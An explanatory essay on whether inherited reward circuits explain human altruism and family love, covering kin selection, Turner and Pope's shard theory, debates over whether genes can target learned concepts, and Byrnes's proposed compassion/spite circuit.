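# Can Evolved Reward Circuitry Explain Human Altruism and Family Care?

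## The claim about inherited reward and the three tests it faces

People feed and protect their relatives, love their adopted children, and sometimes make sacrifices for strangers. A common explanation is that evolution built circuits into the human brain that make caring for others rewarding, and that kindness develops from them. This explanation draws on evolutionary biology for why such circuits would spread, on neuroscience for which circuits they are and what they respond to, and on learning theory for how children come to know who their relatives are, since newborns don't yet know this.

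Natural selection makes the behaviour puzzling. A heritable trait spreads when its carriers leave more descendants than their rivals, and helping someone else usually requires the helper to give something up. A living kidney donor goes through surgery and loses an organ, sometimes for a stranger. Adoptive parents spend twenty years raising a child who may share no recent ancestor with either of them. Charles Darwin saw the difficulty in 1871, when he wrote that a man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*).

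### Altruism in biology and in psychology

When biologists say "altruism", they mean *biological altruism*, which is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected reproduction and raises another's, regardless of motive. A sterile worker ant tending the queen's brood is about as altruistic in this sense as an animal can be, though it presumably has no intentions. *Psychological altruism* is wanting another's good for that person's own sake, regardless of the effect on reproduction. A mother who wants her baby to thrive for the baby's sake is a psychological altruist, even though her care probably raises the number of descendants she leaves. A *prosocial value* is a lasting concern of this kind that a person holds as an end and not only as a means to something else. The reward explanation has to account for prosocial values.

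The standard theory of how biological altruism evolves is kin selection, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread through the relatives' offspring. Hamilton's rule gives the condition, here in the form that The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism* uses:

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and B is the number the recipient can expect to gain. Their relatedness, r, is the probability that the two share a gene at a given place in the genome because both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. For a full sibling, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. For a cousin,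 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so it does not. The cousin would have to gain more than 8 for selection to favour helping. For someone unrelated, r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough.

Family ties are just the most common way of meeting the condition. Hamilton later replaced relatedness, r, with a more general correlation between the genes of helper and recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with a small model in which organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each and two selfish organisms get 5 each, while in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If the pairs form at random, the selfish type does better on average whatever the mix in the population. But if organisms always pair with their own type, altruists eventually replace the selfish type because they get 11 units each instead of 5.

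An animal doesn't have to recognise its kin either. Where relatives live close together, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives. Nearness then works as a *proxy cue*, a simple signal that animals can evolve to respond to and that usually accompanies something they cannot detect directly. Proxy cues can misfire, as when birds feed a cuckoo because they care for whatever chick is in their nest.

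### Why "evolution did it" is half an answer

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread and includes nothing about brains. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished *proximate* explanations of how a trait works in a living organism from *ultimate* explanations of why the organism's lineage came to have it. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, split each kind in two, and *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) sets out the resulting scheme. For a woman's love for her sister, the proximate questions are what mechanism in her brain produces the concern and how that mechanism developed from infancy onwards. The ultimate questions are what evolutionary history the capacity has and how variations in it affected reproduction. Perfect answers to the ultimate questions would leave the proximate ones almost entirely unanswered.

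Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch one August night and flew south. The ultimate explanation is that its ancestors migrated and reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that this explanation doesn't require the bird to have the goal of reproducing, or any goal. The distinction between ultimate and proximate causes also applies when care breaks down. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* lists postpartum depression and the stigma attached to a child's sex among the proximate causes of infanticide, and limited resources and the parents' own survival among the ultimate causes. A person can accept the ultimate explanation without learning anything about depression.

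Economists and anthropologists who study *strong reciprocity*, a disposition to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense, have been accused of presenting a proximate mechanism as an ultimate explanation of human cooperation. In *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, Vromen (2017) argues that they do not do this, because they think the disposition itself needs an evolutionary explanation.

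The two kinds of explanation connect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, the philosopher William FitzPatrick treats real concern for others as a possible proximate mechanism for getting biologically useful cooperation. Genes for such concern spread if, in the circumstances, they leave more copies than the alternatives do. This doesn't make the concern fake. "Selfish gene" is a metaphor for a gene that becomes more common, and natural selection favours every trait through such genes, so by that standard no evolved kindness could be real. FitzPatrick also warns that much of this remains speculative, because a model of how concern could have evolved falls far short of evidence that it did evolve that way. Even a confirmed history would not explain how a genome builds a brain that loves a particular sister.

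### Reward and what a person aims at

The reward explanation is meant to supply that missing proximate half. Here, *reward* means a brain signal that strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, not a pleasant thing such as cake or a hug. Genes specify the wiring of the *inherited reward circuitry*, which lies largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem (old structures deep in the brain) and determines when the signal is sent. An *innate drive* is one such circuit that produces reward or aversion under certain conditions, for example by making eating rewarding when a person is hungry. A *learned value* is something a person comes to care about through experience, partly because of what reward has strengthened.

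Inherited reward might lead a child to care about how someone else feels. Suppose that a small boy has an inherited circuit that responds to smiling faces with reward. He hands a toy to his crying sister, and she stops crying and smiles. The reward signal strengthens whatever was active in his brain just before, when he noticed that she was upset, thought of the toy and held it out. Over many such episodes, noticing that she is upset comes to push him towards helping. Meanwhile, his brain is building a *world-model*, a learned store of concepts and expectations about its surroundings, which represents his sister as a person who can be sad or pleased. His desire attaches to her as the model represents her, so he now wants her to feel better.

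Reward helps explain how he came to want this, but it need not be part of what he wants. Imagine that, as an adult, he is offered a device that would stimulate his reward circuits for the rest of his life, but his sister would die if he accepted. Most people would presumably refuse, which would be very strange if they were after reward. Some people do seek the reward signal, or something close to it, as drug addiction suggests. So the claim is only that a reward that trains a desire need not become the object of that desire. The explanation depends on this claim, because if reward trained only a desire for more reward, these circuits could produce helpful behaviour but not psychological altruism.

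The boy's story has a further difficulty. A gene can perhaps specify a crude detector for smiles, but not which neurons will come to represent "my sister". This problem is called *information inaccessibility*. The boy has to learn the link between smiles in general and his sister in particular.

### The fine-tuning hypothesis and the objections to it

Nothing so far settles how precise the circuits have to be. The *fine-tuning hypothesis* claims that human prosocial values depend on reward circuits that evolution adjusted closely, so that most other settings would not have produced those values. The settings include how much reward a smile triggers compared with food, how quickly the effect wears off, and how strongly fear of strangers counteracts it. If the hypothesis is right, small changes to a few settings would produce adults who did not care much about anyone. A weaker claim, that some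 inherited circuits help make care rewarding, can be true even if almost any settings would work.

In a 2022 online discussion among people interested in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), one participant proposed a strong version of the hypothesis, that human values are mostly rationalisation on top of a delicate balance of short-term reward heuristics. On this view, a long period of natural selection had adjusted the heuristics until they offset one another and kept people more or less cooperative. The group cared about the question because people are learning systems that often come to care about others, and whatever causes this might be worth imitating in AI. Quintin Pope was one of those who had pressed for studying humans in this way. Filan (2023) interviewed him about shard theory, an approach to alignment that focuses on what AI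 training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

A critic in the discussion answered with three objections, one of which was about time. Human brains changed greatly in size within about two million years, which is fairly quick for evolution, and a changed brain may have a different *inductive bias*, a tendency to draw some conclusions and not others from the same experience. Reward settings that trained kindness in the smaller brain might then train something else in the larger one. Selection would have had to keep readjusting those settings while the social world also changed, since everyone else was getting cleverer too. How much this matters depends on whether a larger brain learns different values from the same rewards. If it mostly learns the same ones, circuits that earlier mammals had could have carried over with little change.

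The critic also asked why people still love their families so far from the *ancestral environment*, the range of conditions under which selection shaped the trait. If that love depends on a delicate balance, changes as large as cities, schools and contraception should upset it. This objection assumes that a finely tuned outcome, one sensitive to the settings of the circuits, is also sensitive to surroundings. The survival of family love in modern cities is evidence about the second kind of sensitivity, and an outcome can have the first without it, as a watch needs precisely cut gears but keeps time in nearly any room. The objection does work against a version of the claim in which the heuristics balance only under ancestral conditions, and that does seem to be the version proposed in the discussion.

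The remaining objection was about probability. If few settings produce people who care for each other, and reaching them took a lot of adjustment, then the hypothesis starts out less likely than a rival that works with many settings. (This appeals to a *simplicity prior*, which gives a hypothesis less initial probability the more information it takes to state.) But selection does not pick settings blindly. Another participant replied, roughly, that evolution can handle a lot of complexity, that it has tried an enormous number of tweaks in the real world, and that care for others is among the things it has optimized most. This also partly answers the worry about time. However, it is a general point about what selection can do, and the critic had already complained that "evolution did it" explains how a mechanism might have arisen but not how it works.

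### Rival accounts

All three objections target close tuning, so an account that needs less of it could survive them even if the fine-tuning hypothesis did not. The critic's side of the 2022 discussion favoured crude rewards plus learning, in which genes supply a few rough signals and the rest comes from ordinary development, much as in the story of the boy and his sister. A second account attributes more to the genome, namely a dedicated social circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes one such proposal, a mechanism that automatically produces a feeling of concern at the sight of suffering. Others think that empathy is a by-product that a brain good at learning and predicting would show without any selection for empathy itself. The encyclopedia discusses a parallel idea, that people make moral judgements because they are intelligent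 and reflective, not because selection favoured that capacity in particular.

Culture is the other main candidate. People learn norms of sharing and fairness from those around them. According to the theory of *cultural group selection*, these norms spread because groups that hold them outcompete or absorb other groups, or because other groups imitate them. This account is hard to separate from the genetic ones. Vromen explains that where a community excludes norm-breakers from food-sharing and mating, people who readily internalise norms leave more children, so a history of cultural norms can change the genes. The researchers whose work he describes do not think that culture alone produced strong reciprocity.

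## Whether genes can aim reward at thoughts about other people

A boy who learns to comfort his sister ends up with a desire that genes could not have specified in advance, even if genes built the smile detector that helped train it. If evolution adjusted how much reward people get for thinking about their families, some inherited circuit must be able to respond to those thoughts.

### Turner's argument from learned concepts

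In July 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher in AI alignment, argued that genes cannot directly specify a circuit that rewards thoughts about other people. He began with the example of a developer who wants an AI system to value trees and plans to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. The system will learn the concept of a tree during training. Before then the concept doesn't exist, and nobody can say which parts of the network will encode it or in what form, so nobody can write code to look it up.

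Turner thought that the same obstacle applies to genes. A person's world-model is probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The fine connections there probably start out close to random, and experience then shapes them. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, so the particular neurons that encode "death" or "my family" presumably vary much more. An inherited circuit would need to connect to those neurons, but genes don't specify where they are.

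Unlike the cells that represent thoughts about other people, the cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in predictable places, so genes could wire a crude detector for cute faces to them and connect that detector to reward. Turner did not dispute that such circuits could exist. He concluded that genes specify fairly simple things: some sensory detectors, the brain's general layout, its learning rules, and settings such as how fast each region learns.

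Turner denied that genes specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about her family. Genes help build the whole brain, and he never denied that they influence what people come to value.

Turner's essay drew on the work of Steven Byrnes, who calls the difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part whose logic the genes specify, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares the contents of the learning part to a vast table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, some entries in that table represent the news. The news triggers inherited social reactions, so something must connect the right entries to the right circuits.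 Byrnes assumes the brain can do this and asks how.

Turner was less sure that genes have a way to pick out learned concepts. He thought that at least one of three things must be true: genes do this by a method that AI developers could copy, they do it by a method that developers could not copy, or they have no direct way to pick out the great majority of interesting thoughts and concepts. He believed the third. The difference between the first two doesn't matter for human kindness, and different possibilities may be true of different concepts. One commenter on the essay guessed that genes reach about half the concepts on Turner's list, including family and status, through rough proxies, and pointed out that people have specific bodily reactions to some of these. Turner replied that he saw no reason to expect fewer such reactions if genes had no access to the concepts.

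### People born blind, and Turner's changing estimate

Perhaps the concept of a person forms in a predictable place, which an inherited circuit could check. In sighted people, the neurons that detect edges are in a known part of the cortex. Shape detectors might reliably form in another spot, and the concept of a person at a regular distance from both. Turner answered that the cortex of someone born blind develops a very different division of labour, so the circuit would check the wrong place. If such a circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind should care less.

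Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, made a related argument on the podcast AXRP. He said that blind people hardly differ from sighted people in their morals, although they learn from very different experience and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. He added that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else. Pope offered no measurements of blind people's concern for others, but it would be surprising if they were callous. A participant in the earlier discussion raised a better objection, that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to the computation it performs, so the layout could change a lot without moving the concept of a person. Turner also acknowledged that the argument rules out only circuits that work by checking a location.

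At first he gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate to about 8%, though this was for the claim that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3% because of an argument from the 1950s about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had attributed their pecking to innate forces, and Daniel Lehrman replied with research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This research is a good reason to be careful with the word "innate", but it seems to be weak evidence about what genes can bring about, since practically every chick develops in an egg and ends up pecking.

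In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate tenfold, to 30%, after researchers developed *gradient routing*, a way of training a neural network so that what it learns from certain data ends up in a chosen region. If brain development works at all like this, concepts might form in roughly predictable areas. Turner said only that this seems possible. Such a large increase after one engineering result suggests that much of his earlier confidence came from nobody having thought of a workable method.

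### Complex values from crude rewards

If genes cannot directly reward thoughts about people, it is puzzling that nearly everyone cares about someone. Turner and Pope proposed shard theory as an answer in September 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such a learned influence on decisions, active in some contexts and dormant in others, a *shard*. In their theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards.

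Reward can also spread beyond the things that inherited detectors respond to. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a dog whose trainer always makes a certain sound before giving it a treat. Eventually the sound works as a reward by itself. In the same way, a child who gets reward from his sister's smile might start to get it from her footsteps on the stairs, and later from planning to visit her.

This bears on how much tuning evolution had to do. Turner endorsed another participant's summary of the theory, in which human values come from one general learning process plus evolved nudges towards things like friendship and eating when hungry. On this account, the nudges have barely changed since our ancestors were non-human primates, and human values differ from those of chimpanzees mostly because the human learning process is larger and learns from different surroundings.

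But a crude circuit can still need precise settings. Even if a smile detector is very simple, the amount of reward it produces may have to fall within narrow limits for the child to grow up caring about anyone. Shard theory offers an account of where the complexity of human values comes from, but it doesn't cover how wide the range of workable settings is, which is the subject of the fine-tuning hypothesis.

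It is also not obvious why children don't just become skilled flatterers, since a lie that makes someone smile will produce the same reward as a kindness. One participant raised this problem and thought that people stay fairly honest because they cannot reliably deceive one another and because others respond to how they behave. Turner replied that what matters is which thoughts reward strengthens, whatever social arrangements lead to the reward. That may be right, but if those arrangements determine which thoughts are strengthened, they also help explain human kindness.

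### Chicks that follow the wrong parent

The most detailed reply to Turner came from a participant who thought evolution had solved information inaccessibility many times, by what he called *proxy matching*. Genes specify a simple circuit that responds to a proxy cue. During a critical period early in life, this circuit trains a much better detector in the part of the brain that learns, and the learned detector then takes over.

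His main example was imprinting. A newly hatched chick has an inherited circuit that responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. While the chick follows the object, its brain learns what this particular bird looks like. After that, the chick follows its actual parents and ignores other large moving things. The genes therefore don't have to encode a description of the parent, only a cue good enough to distinguish it from whatever else is near the nest in the first days of life.

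Proxy matching predicts that anything activating the crude circuit during the critical period will train the detector, even if it barely resembles a hen. Chicks imprint on humans, and young birds have imprinted on gliders. Such errors should be hard to undo after the critical period, because the crude circuit no longer trains the detector. If genes completely described the parent, these errors would not occur, so they are good evidence for proxy matching.

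The participant thought that much human feeling develops similarly. People show emotion through their faces, voices and pupil size, all of which a simple inherited circuit could detect. The brain could use these cues to learn to represent what another person is feeling, and then draw on that representation when it imagines how that person would react. He also proposed using the amount of cortex a brain has devoted to modelling someone as a crude measure of kinship.

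Turner was not persuaded that this answered his argument. Imprinting relies on things the chick can see, and he had said from the start that genes can wire circuits to the senses. To show that genes had overcome the obstacle, someone would have to name a proxy for a concept with no reliable appearance, such as "this person is cheating me". The candidates he had thought of, such as detecting physiological anger, seemed implausible to him.

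That demand is fair for cheating, but it matters less for love of family, because a child can see, hear and smell the people who look after it. These cues are enough if they lead to the right concept, even if no gene refers to the concept itself.

The inherited detector might do so in two ways, as another participant pointed out. It might only send reward, so that the animal learns a concept of its parent because the concept helps it get more reward. Or it might help build the concept and leave a lasting connection between the concept and other inherited circuits, which could then act on the concept directly. Natural selection could favour either, and a brain could use both. The first fits shard theory as Turner and Pope presented it. If the lasting connection exists, genes have considerably more influence over learned concepts than the word "inaccessible" suggests.

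### Signals from the body, and concepts picked out by example

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had overlooked most of evolutionary history. Organisms with no nervous system find food, avoid danger and reproduce. So genes were, in some sense, specifying goals through chemical control systems in the body long before the cortex evolved. When it did, evolution could connect it to these older systems through *interoception*, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, so the cortex didn't have to get its goals from raw sight and sound.

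In Kulveit's account, the newer brain areas learn to predict these bodily signals along with everything else. Meeting a threatening stranger triggers a chemical fear response. The brain learns to predict that response, so its concept of such a stranger becomes tied to the older circuit without any gene having to locate the concept. Kulveit said anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their body responds.

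Turner agreed that his essay should have said more about the older control systems, but he asked whether anyone knew that genes gain access to abstract concepts through them. The exercise with the armed stranger doesn't settle this, because it shows only that an adult's concept is linked to a bodily reaction, and a lifetime of ordinary association could have produced that link. But if ordinary association reliably produces such links in nearly everyone, genes can depend on it. According to a reply to Kulveit, bodily signals probably don't make love of family any easier to specify, though family may not be very inaccessible to begin with, since some relatives are usually within sight or hearing.

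One participant suggested that genes could also pick out a concept by examples. If they stored ten pictures of trees, then once the brain had formed, some process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten. He meant that a few rough conditions can single out a concept without defining it, not that genes actually store pictures. Death, for instance, follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves people unable to do anything. A concept that satisfies all three conditions is probably the concept of death, even in someone who also believes in ghosts.

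Pope objected that concepts of death vary too much between cultures for this to work, and that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and is more than a long sleep. If the aversion were built in, he would expect children to acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept. He thought that people dislike the idea of death because it would end everything else they value. Turner accepted that selecting concepts by example was possible in principle, but it reminded him of AI alignment proposals that are hard to refute on paper but fail when tried. The conditions for picking out death also rely on concepts such as illness and sleep, which he thought were mostly inaccessible to genes too.

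Caring about others could depend on conditions much closer to the senses. One participant imagined a circuit that stores the face a baby sees most often and links it to reward. The other side replied that genes could well do that, but that it would not count as locating the concept of "family" in the world-model. By this stage, the disagreement was more about terminology than about what genes can achieve.

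### What heritability can and cannot show

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory on different grounds. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory, one that gives genes too small a part in forming values, and he thought that research on twins contradicted it. Twin studies estimate *heritability*, which is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for:

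heritability = V_G / V_P

Here V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G is the part due to genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller listed many heritable traits, including prosociality, cognitive empathy and parenting behaviour. He also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. In one study, the heritability of children's prosocial behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven, whereas he took shard theory to predict that heritability would fall from birth onwards as upbringing takes over.

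Turner had already answered a similar objection with the example of mathematical ability. It is heritable, yet there was little selection for it in the ancestral environment, and genes can hardly refer to the concepts of algebra. Presumably some people inherit slightly better learning settings in the brain regions that end up handling mathematics. The same could be true of kindness. Conversely, a trait can be genetically specified but have low heritability. Genes specify a hand with five fingers, for example, but much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents.

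Pope expected genes to account for roughly half of the variation in most traits, including values. Shard theory was a claim about how genes have this effect. Someone whose inherited circuits give unusually strong reward for sugar will probably grow up to love sweets, even without a gene for liking ice cream. Byrnes thought heritability should rise with age if people inherit different reward circuitry, because they need time to find a way of life that suits it. A sheltered child may not come across an idea she would find very attractive, but she probably will as an adult.

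Miller also asked, more generally, why values should be any harder for genes to build than spines and retinas, which they build without access to a finished one. The reply was that a spine doesn't depend on what its owner learns. Babies blink from birth, which suggests that genes specify the wiring for blinking, but they aren't born wanting dollar bills. Differences in how much adults want money may well be heritable, but the explanation has to include something that children learn.

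One participant suggested that a better test would be to look for a genetic variant whose only noticeable effect is on how its carriers think about one thing, such as seeking power. Such a variant would show that genes have fine control over particular concepts, even if the mechanism is indirect. Twin studies cannot provide this evidence, because they don't show whether the same genes also affect many other traits.

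Heritable variation in concern for others is better evidence about how precisely the relevant circuits must be set than about whether genes can aim reward at thoughts about other people. If genes make people differ in how much they care about others, any human population contains many slightly different settings of these circuits, and most people still love somebody. This counts against the idea that small changes would abolish concern for others. The evidence is limited because everyone alive descends from ancestors who passed through the same selection, and the settings found in living people probably cover only a small part of the possible range.

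Pope drew a bolder conclusion from the same variation. Among 1,024 random people ranked by how caring they are, the person at the top will be far more caring than the one in the middle. Halving the group only ten times is enough to pick her out, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. He inferred that it would be fairly easy to make people more caring by acting on their genes and experiences. A participant replied that the exercise works only because people are already much more caring than minds put together at random.

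### Reliable influence without direct access

Genes can therefore reliably influence a concept that they cannot locate. Nearly every sighted person has neurons that respond to edges. Turner doubts that genes specify these neurons directly. He thinks a brain that learns to make sense of ordinary visual scenes will develop them anyway. Small inherited biases can also steer what a brain learns. Babies probably look at faces more than at other things, so they learn more about faces. Some researchers now think the fear of snakes develops in a similar way, because the visual system pays extra attention to snake-like shapes and this makes people more likely to learn to fear them.

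This kind of influence depends on suitable surroundings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and the effect seems automatic. But when researchers tested people in 16 societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. The researchers suspected that people learn to see it by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings.

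An experiment on rats comes closer to showing an inherited circuit acting on a learned concept. As Pope described it on AXRP, experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. They then injected the rats with a compound that mimics the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get water out of it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

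Reward alone cannot explain this, because it had only taught the rats to stay away. Pope follows Byrnes in thinking that genes give the rat a predictor for the taste of salt. Through experience, the predictor learns which things in the rat's world-model come before that taste, so it comes to respond to the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, a second inherited circuit makes whatever the predictor responds to attractive. Pope calls this learned link a "pointer". It lets genes change how the rat feels about a sprayer even though they contain nothing about sprayers.

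A predictor attached to an inherited detector for smiles or crying might work the same way in people. It could learn to respond to the thought of an absent sister. But another person's happiness, unlike the taste of salt, has no single sign, and people can fake the signs it does have. Pope speculated that inherited circuits might also detect emotions from patterns of activity across the whole brain, since researchers can use scalp electrodes to classify emotional states better than chance. Byrnes has proposed a particular circuit for sympathy, which would need to handle varied and faked signs and keep working as the other person changes. A boy whose predictor was first trained on his sister's round toddler face will usually still love her when she is fifteen and looks quite different.

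## A proposed inherited circuit for sympathy and the wish for approval

Steven Byrnes proposes that a brain learns to recognise its owner's pain, and that inherited wiring then uses this learned recognition to register pain in someone else. His circuit for sympathy therefore does not depend on an inherited detector for other people's happiness or pain. He published the idea in November 2024 and has revised it several times. The latest preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* came out on 27 May 2026. It is the most detailed attempt so far to specify which circuits make people care about each other.

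Suppose Nadia sees her friend Tom shut his fingers in a car door. That evening, alone at home, she thinks about how his hand probably still hurts. Both times, she is upset and wants him to feel better. The proposed circuit has to produce this reaction both when she can see or hear him and when she is only thinking about him.

### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes calls the two parts of the brain the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, he puts the learning part at more than 90% of the brain. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum, and the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotional learning. The learning part's connections start out random, so it produces nothing useful at first. The steering part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and the inherited reward circuitry. It sends the learning part rewards and other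 training signals. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards.

The steering part has crude senses of its own. The eyes send signals to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as those of a scuttling spider. But the steering part has no concept of a friend or a car door, which raises the symbol grounding problem.

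Some evidence from other animals fits this division. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if genes specify many separate circuits there and a more uniform learning system elsewhere. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals. None of this is evidence for a sympathy circuit, since a brain could have these two parts and produce sympathy in some other way.

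### Noticing a person who is not there

The circuit starts with inherited detectors for other humans, which respond to things like faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, for example when they mate, fight or look after young. He thinks the detectors all trigger a fast, involuntary reaction, the *social attention reflex*. When Nadia sees Tom, this reflex turns her eyes and thoughts towards him.

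In the evening there is nothing for the detectors to detect. Byrnes's solution is a *short-term predictor*, a group of neurons that works like the rats' salt predictor. It learns to predict a signal in the steering part from whatever is active in the learning part. The actual signal then corrects the prediction:

error = actual signal − predicted signal

The predictor's connections change to make the error smaller next time. Over the years, Nadia's reflex has often fired while the neurons that represent Tom were active, so a predictor has learned to respond to those neurons. The prediction can set off the reflex by itself, just as people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, so thinking about Tom is enough to trigger Nadia's reflex.

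One reader objected that this kind of learning would be too indiscriminate. If a spider once landed on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the person who saw it should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted this, but thought the effect would usually be too weak to notice. The predictor would treat the bike, the basement and the lighting as separate, weak signs of danger. The person would feel something only if several of these signs occurred together again or if spiders kept appearing on bikes. Uneventful encounters with bikes would wear the association away.

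### Reading Tom's pain through Nadia's own

The reflex detects that another person is involved but not how he feels. Byrnes proposes that a predictor trained on Nadia's own feelings supplies that information. Her cortex has learned concepts for bodily sensations, including pain. The predictor learns which of these concepts are active when the steering part has an actual pain signal. Byrnes calls such a predictor an *interoceptive concept finder*.

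Byrnes proposes that predictors such as the one for anger learn only while a person is paying attention to her own body. At other times they still make predictions but do not change. Suppose Nadia is reading a novel in which a character is furious. Her concept of rage is active, but her body is fairly calm. If her anger predictor kept learning, it would start to learn that the concept of rage is a poor sign of whether she is angry. The steering part has some control over when the predictors learn through involuntary attention, as when an itchy insect bite makes someone think about her arm.

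When Tom shuts his fingers in the door, the social attention reflex does the opposite and withdraws Nadia's attention from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her concepts of bodily feelings no longer have to match what she is feeling, so they settle into whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about Tom. She knows that crushed fingers hurt, so the concept of pain becomes active and the pain predictor responds. Its signal passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex, so the steering part can treat the signal as being about someone else.

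Byrnes calls this brief reading a *transient empathetic simulation*, though he admits the name may be too grand for a learned association between Tom and pain. Nadia doesn't have to imagine being Tom or feel pain in her own fingers. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he contrasts it with ordinary empathy, which lasts longer, often takes effort, and makes one person's feelings match another's.

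This arrangement could handle varied and faked signs of emotion. Nadia might work out that Tom is in pain from his face, his silence or a text message, and each would activate the same concept. If he fakes a wince, the circuit responds only if she believes him. Byrnes doubts that social responses depend mainly on inherited detectors for facial expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is an impression rather than a measurement, as is Quintin Pope's similar remark about blind people's morals.

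Another reader objected that the thoughts "she's happy" and "I'm happy" are similar, but neither is much like feeling happy, so the overlap between thought and feeling would be too unreliable for a predictor to use. The reader added that if thinking "she's happy" made people happy, they could cheer themselves up all day by telling themselves that their friends were happy. Byrnes answered that people learn from their own experience which outward signs go with which feelings, and that the association also works in reverse, from another person's smile to the concept of pleasure. He also pointed out that people generally can't make themselves believe a friend is happy when they know she isn't. His point about belief is convincing. His point about learned associations explains how a smile could activate the concept, but not why the concept would be active strongly enough to drive a predictor.

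In 2026, Byrnes changed this part of the theory the most. The earlier text described two predictors. If Nadia had a tyrannical boss, one would respond to how stressful the boss was for Nadia, and the other to how stressed the boss seemed. He still thinks the brain has both kinds, but the explanation now needs only the second. He also removed a partly incorrect example about learning rates. He renamed the "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species) flag the social attention reflex. The new name suggests a brief event rather than a lasting state, and it made him less inclined to look for the reflex in the middle of the hypothalamus. The basic mechanism is the same in both versions.

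### How a friend's pain becomes a reward signal

A signal that Tom is in pain gives Nadia no reason to help him until it affects her reward. Byrnes adds two quantities that determine this effect. One is a setting for whether she sees Tom as a friend or an enemy. The other is her *arousal*, here meaning a brief jump in alertness when she notices or thinks of someone, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. For example, Nadia may feel equally warm towards her neighbour and her boss but react more strongly to her boss's moods.

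Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to a multiplication:

reward ≈ A × F × P

A is arousal. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. P is how the other person seems to feel, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. A negative reward weakens the thoughts and actions that came before it. With arbitrary numbers, suppose A = 3, Tom is a friend with F = 1, and his pain makes P = −2. The reward is 3 × 1 × −2 = −6, so his pain is bad for Nadia. If he were an enemy with F = −1, the reward would be +6 and she would enjoy his pain. Byrnes calls this the *compassion / spite circuit*.

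If Nadia brings some ice and the pain stops, P and the reward both rise to zero, and she experiences that rise as relief. But people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed that anyone was suffering. Sympathy cannot explain this, because it only returns the reward to zero. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval.

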